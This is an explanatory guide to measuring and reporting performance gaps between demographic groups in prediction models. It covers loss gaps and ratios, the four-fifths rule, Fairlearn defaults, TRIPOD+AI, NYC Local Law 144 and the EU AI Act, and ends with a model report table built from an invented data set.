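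In the Alzheimer's study, whether the model exceeds the limit depends on whether each group is compared with another group or with the overall result. The main measure is the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model ranks correctly by who develops dementia first. It was 0.830 for people aged 70 or under and 0.760 for older people, a gap of 0.070, which exceeds the limit. But the paper's table lists each group's distance from the overall result of 0.801, and the largest of those distances is 0.041, which is within the limit.

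A limit of 0.05 is even harder to justify for an arbitrary loss. In the invented data set, group B's log loss is 0.040 nats higher than group A's, which is within the limit, but the same gap measured in bits is 0.058, which exceeds it. For rare outcomes, squared errors are so small that two groups with losses of 0.01 and 0.05 would pass.

### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule, or 80% rule, comes from US employment practice. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* explains that it is only one of several statistics that can support an initial case of discrimination. A court would still look for a causal link and examine the circumstances. An employer that passes the test can still face a legal challenge. The guide argues that the rule has no validity outside US federal employment law, and warns that applying it elsewhere can give developers a false sense of legal security.

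The rule compares rates of a favourable outcome, so applying it to a model's errors requires defining what counts as favourable. Parikh and colleagues count a scan as a success if its Dice score exceeds 0.8. For the automated outlines supplied with their data, the younger group's success rate was 0.70 times the older group's, which fails the rule. The two rates differed by 0.089, so they must have been about 20.6% and 29.5%. The failure rates were then about 79.4% and 70.5%, and the lower is 0.89 times the higher, which passes the rule.

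The age groups in the invented data set show the same problem. The ratio of their log losses is 0.50, which fails, but the ratio of the geometric mean probabilities that the model gave to the actual outcomes is 0.82, which passes.

A tolerance is easier to defend if it is based on consequences, such as how many extra missed diagnoses per 1,000 patients the people affected would accept. The evaluator should also set the tolerance before seeing the results.

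### What software returns by default

Fairlearn's default method for computing a difference, "between_groups", subtracts the lowest group result from the highest. The alternative, "to_overall", gives the largest absolute difference between any group's result and the overall result. The table shows both differences for the invented data set, along with the default ratio, which is the lowest loss divided by the highest.

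| Attribute | Difference, between groups | Difference, to overall | Ratio, between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.94 |
| Age | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.50 |
| Ethnicity | 0.120 | 0.110 | 0.71 |

The default difference is largest for age, but the "to_overall" difference is largest for ethnicity, because group E is too small to have much effect on the overall loss. A report that mentions only "the Fairlearn difference" is therefore ambiguous.

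Defaults vary by library. Oracle's *Fairness* documentation, for example, lists a ratio as the default for comparing how often a model gives each group a positive prediction.

Some functions also combine several comparisons. Fairlearn's equalized odds difference is the larger of two gaps, one in true positive rates and one in false positive rates. In the example in Fairlearn's guide, which has 18 people in three groups, the difference is 1.0, the largest possible. Recalculating it from the listed data shows that this comes from false positive rates of 100% in one group and 0% in another. These rates are based on only two people without the outcome in the first group and one in the second.

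Fairlearn can calculate bootstrap intervals for the overall result and for each group, so users can check for this kind of problem. Fairlearn's assessment guide suggests reporting the worst group's performance when the aim is to give everyone a minimum quality of service.

The tutorial *Group Fairness Metrics* recommends looking at the full table of groups, because a single number doesn't show which groups it compares or what their results are. In its invented hiring data, the model selected 22.6% of men, 14.9% of women and 10.8% of non-binary applicants, but the summary gives only a difference of 0.12 and a ratio of 0.48. The tutorial also lists the number of people next to each rate because some groups are small. When it divides applicants by test score as well, one group has only 22 people, and the model selected five of them.

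### What guidelines and laws ask for

TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for papers on clinical prediction models, recommends reporting performance with confidence intervals, including for important sociodemographic groups. It also recommends describing any steps taken to make the model fairer, but it doesn't prescribe a summary measure or a tolerance for differences between groups. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* cites the TRIPOD guidelines but gives confidence intervals only for all patients combined.

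New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use in hiring and promotion, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. An independent auditor has to calculate an **impact ratio** for each category by dividing the category's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any category. The categories are sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. If the software produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the category that scores above the overall median. The law sets no minimum ratio.

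An auditor who leaves out a category with less than 2% of the data has to justify the exclusion and still publish the number of people in the category and their selection rate, so readers can calculate the missing ratio. Impact ratios don't measure loss, because software that selected applicants at random would have ratios close to 1, however bad its choices were.

The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation that includes each system's overall expected accuracy, its accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom they intend it to be used, and how they tested for potentially discriminatory impacts. The Act sets no limit on gaps or ratios between groups. Its original timetable applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, so developers need to check the date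 for their type of system.

### A model report

The table below reports on the invented data set. Losses are mean log losses in nats on 10,000 test cases, one per person. Gaps and ratios compare each group with the group that has the lowest loss for the same attribute. The brackets contain 95% intervals, which assume a standard deviation of 0.6 within each group and are not adjusted for the number of comparisons.

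| Group | People | Log loss | Loss gap | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 0.300 (0.288 to 0.312) | | |
| Women | 5,000 | 0.290 (0.273 to 0.307) | Lowest | Lowest |
| Men | 5,000 | 0.310 (0.293 to 0.327) | 0.020 (−0.004 to 0.044) | 1.07 (0.99 to 1.16) |
| Below median age | 5,000 | 0.200 (0.183 to 0.217) | Lowest | Lowest |
| At or above median age | 5,000 | 0.400 (0.383 to 0.417) | 0.200 (0.176 to 0.224) | 2.00 (1.82 to 2.19) |
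| Ethnic group A | 8,000 | 0.290 (0.277 to 0.303) | Lowest | Lowest |
| Ethnic group B | 1,000 | 0.330 (0.293 to 0.367) | 0.040 (0.001 to 0.079) | 1.14 (1.01 to 1.28) |
| Ethnic group C | 600 | 0.340 (0.292 to 0.388) | 0.050 (0.000 to 0.100) | 1.17 (1.01 to 1.36) |
| Ethnic group D | 300 | 0.350 (0.282 to 0.418) | 0.060 (−0.009 to 0.129) | 1.21 (0.99 to 1.47) |
| Ethnic group E | 100 | 0.410 (0.292 to 0.528) | 0.120 (0.002 to 0.238) | 1.41 (1.06 to 1.89) |

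Each item has a purpose:

- The overall loss shows whether the model is any good, and a later report can use it to check whether a smaller gap came at the cost of accuracy.
- Group sizes show how many people each result describes and let readers check the overall loss.
- Group losses identify the worst-served group. Readers can also use them to calculate any other summary measure, or to find out whether developers closed a gap by levelling down.
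- Intervals prevent readers from treating group E's loss as if it were as precise as group A's.
- The gap gives the extra loss per person, and the ratio shows how large that is relative to the lower loss.
- The name and units of the loss are necessary because the size of the gap depends on them.

The report also needs a short interpretation, or readers may just pick out the largest number. Here it could read: "The model's loss is about twice as high for people at or above the median age as for younger people. It is also higher for people outside ethnic group A, taken together, but the data don't establish which of the smaller groups are affected. There is no clear evidence of a difference between women and men, although a gap of up to about 0.04 is possible."

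A report on a real model should also give the median age, explain how the evaluators formed the ethnic categories, and state how many people had missing information. The number of people with the outcome in each group and the loss from predicting only the outcome's prevalence would help readers judge whether older people's outcomes are simply harder to predict. A second table should combine sex and age, because the separate averages could hide a much higher loss for older women. If the developers trained several models, the main table should describe the one they intend to use.
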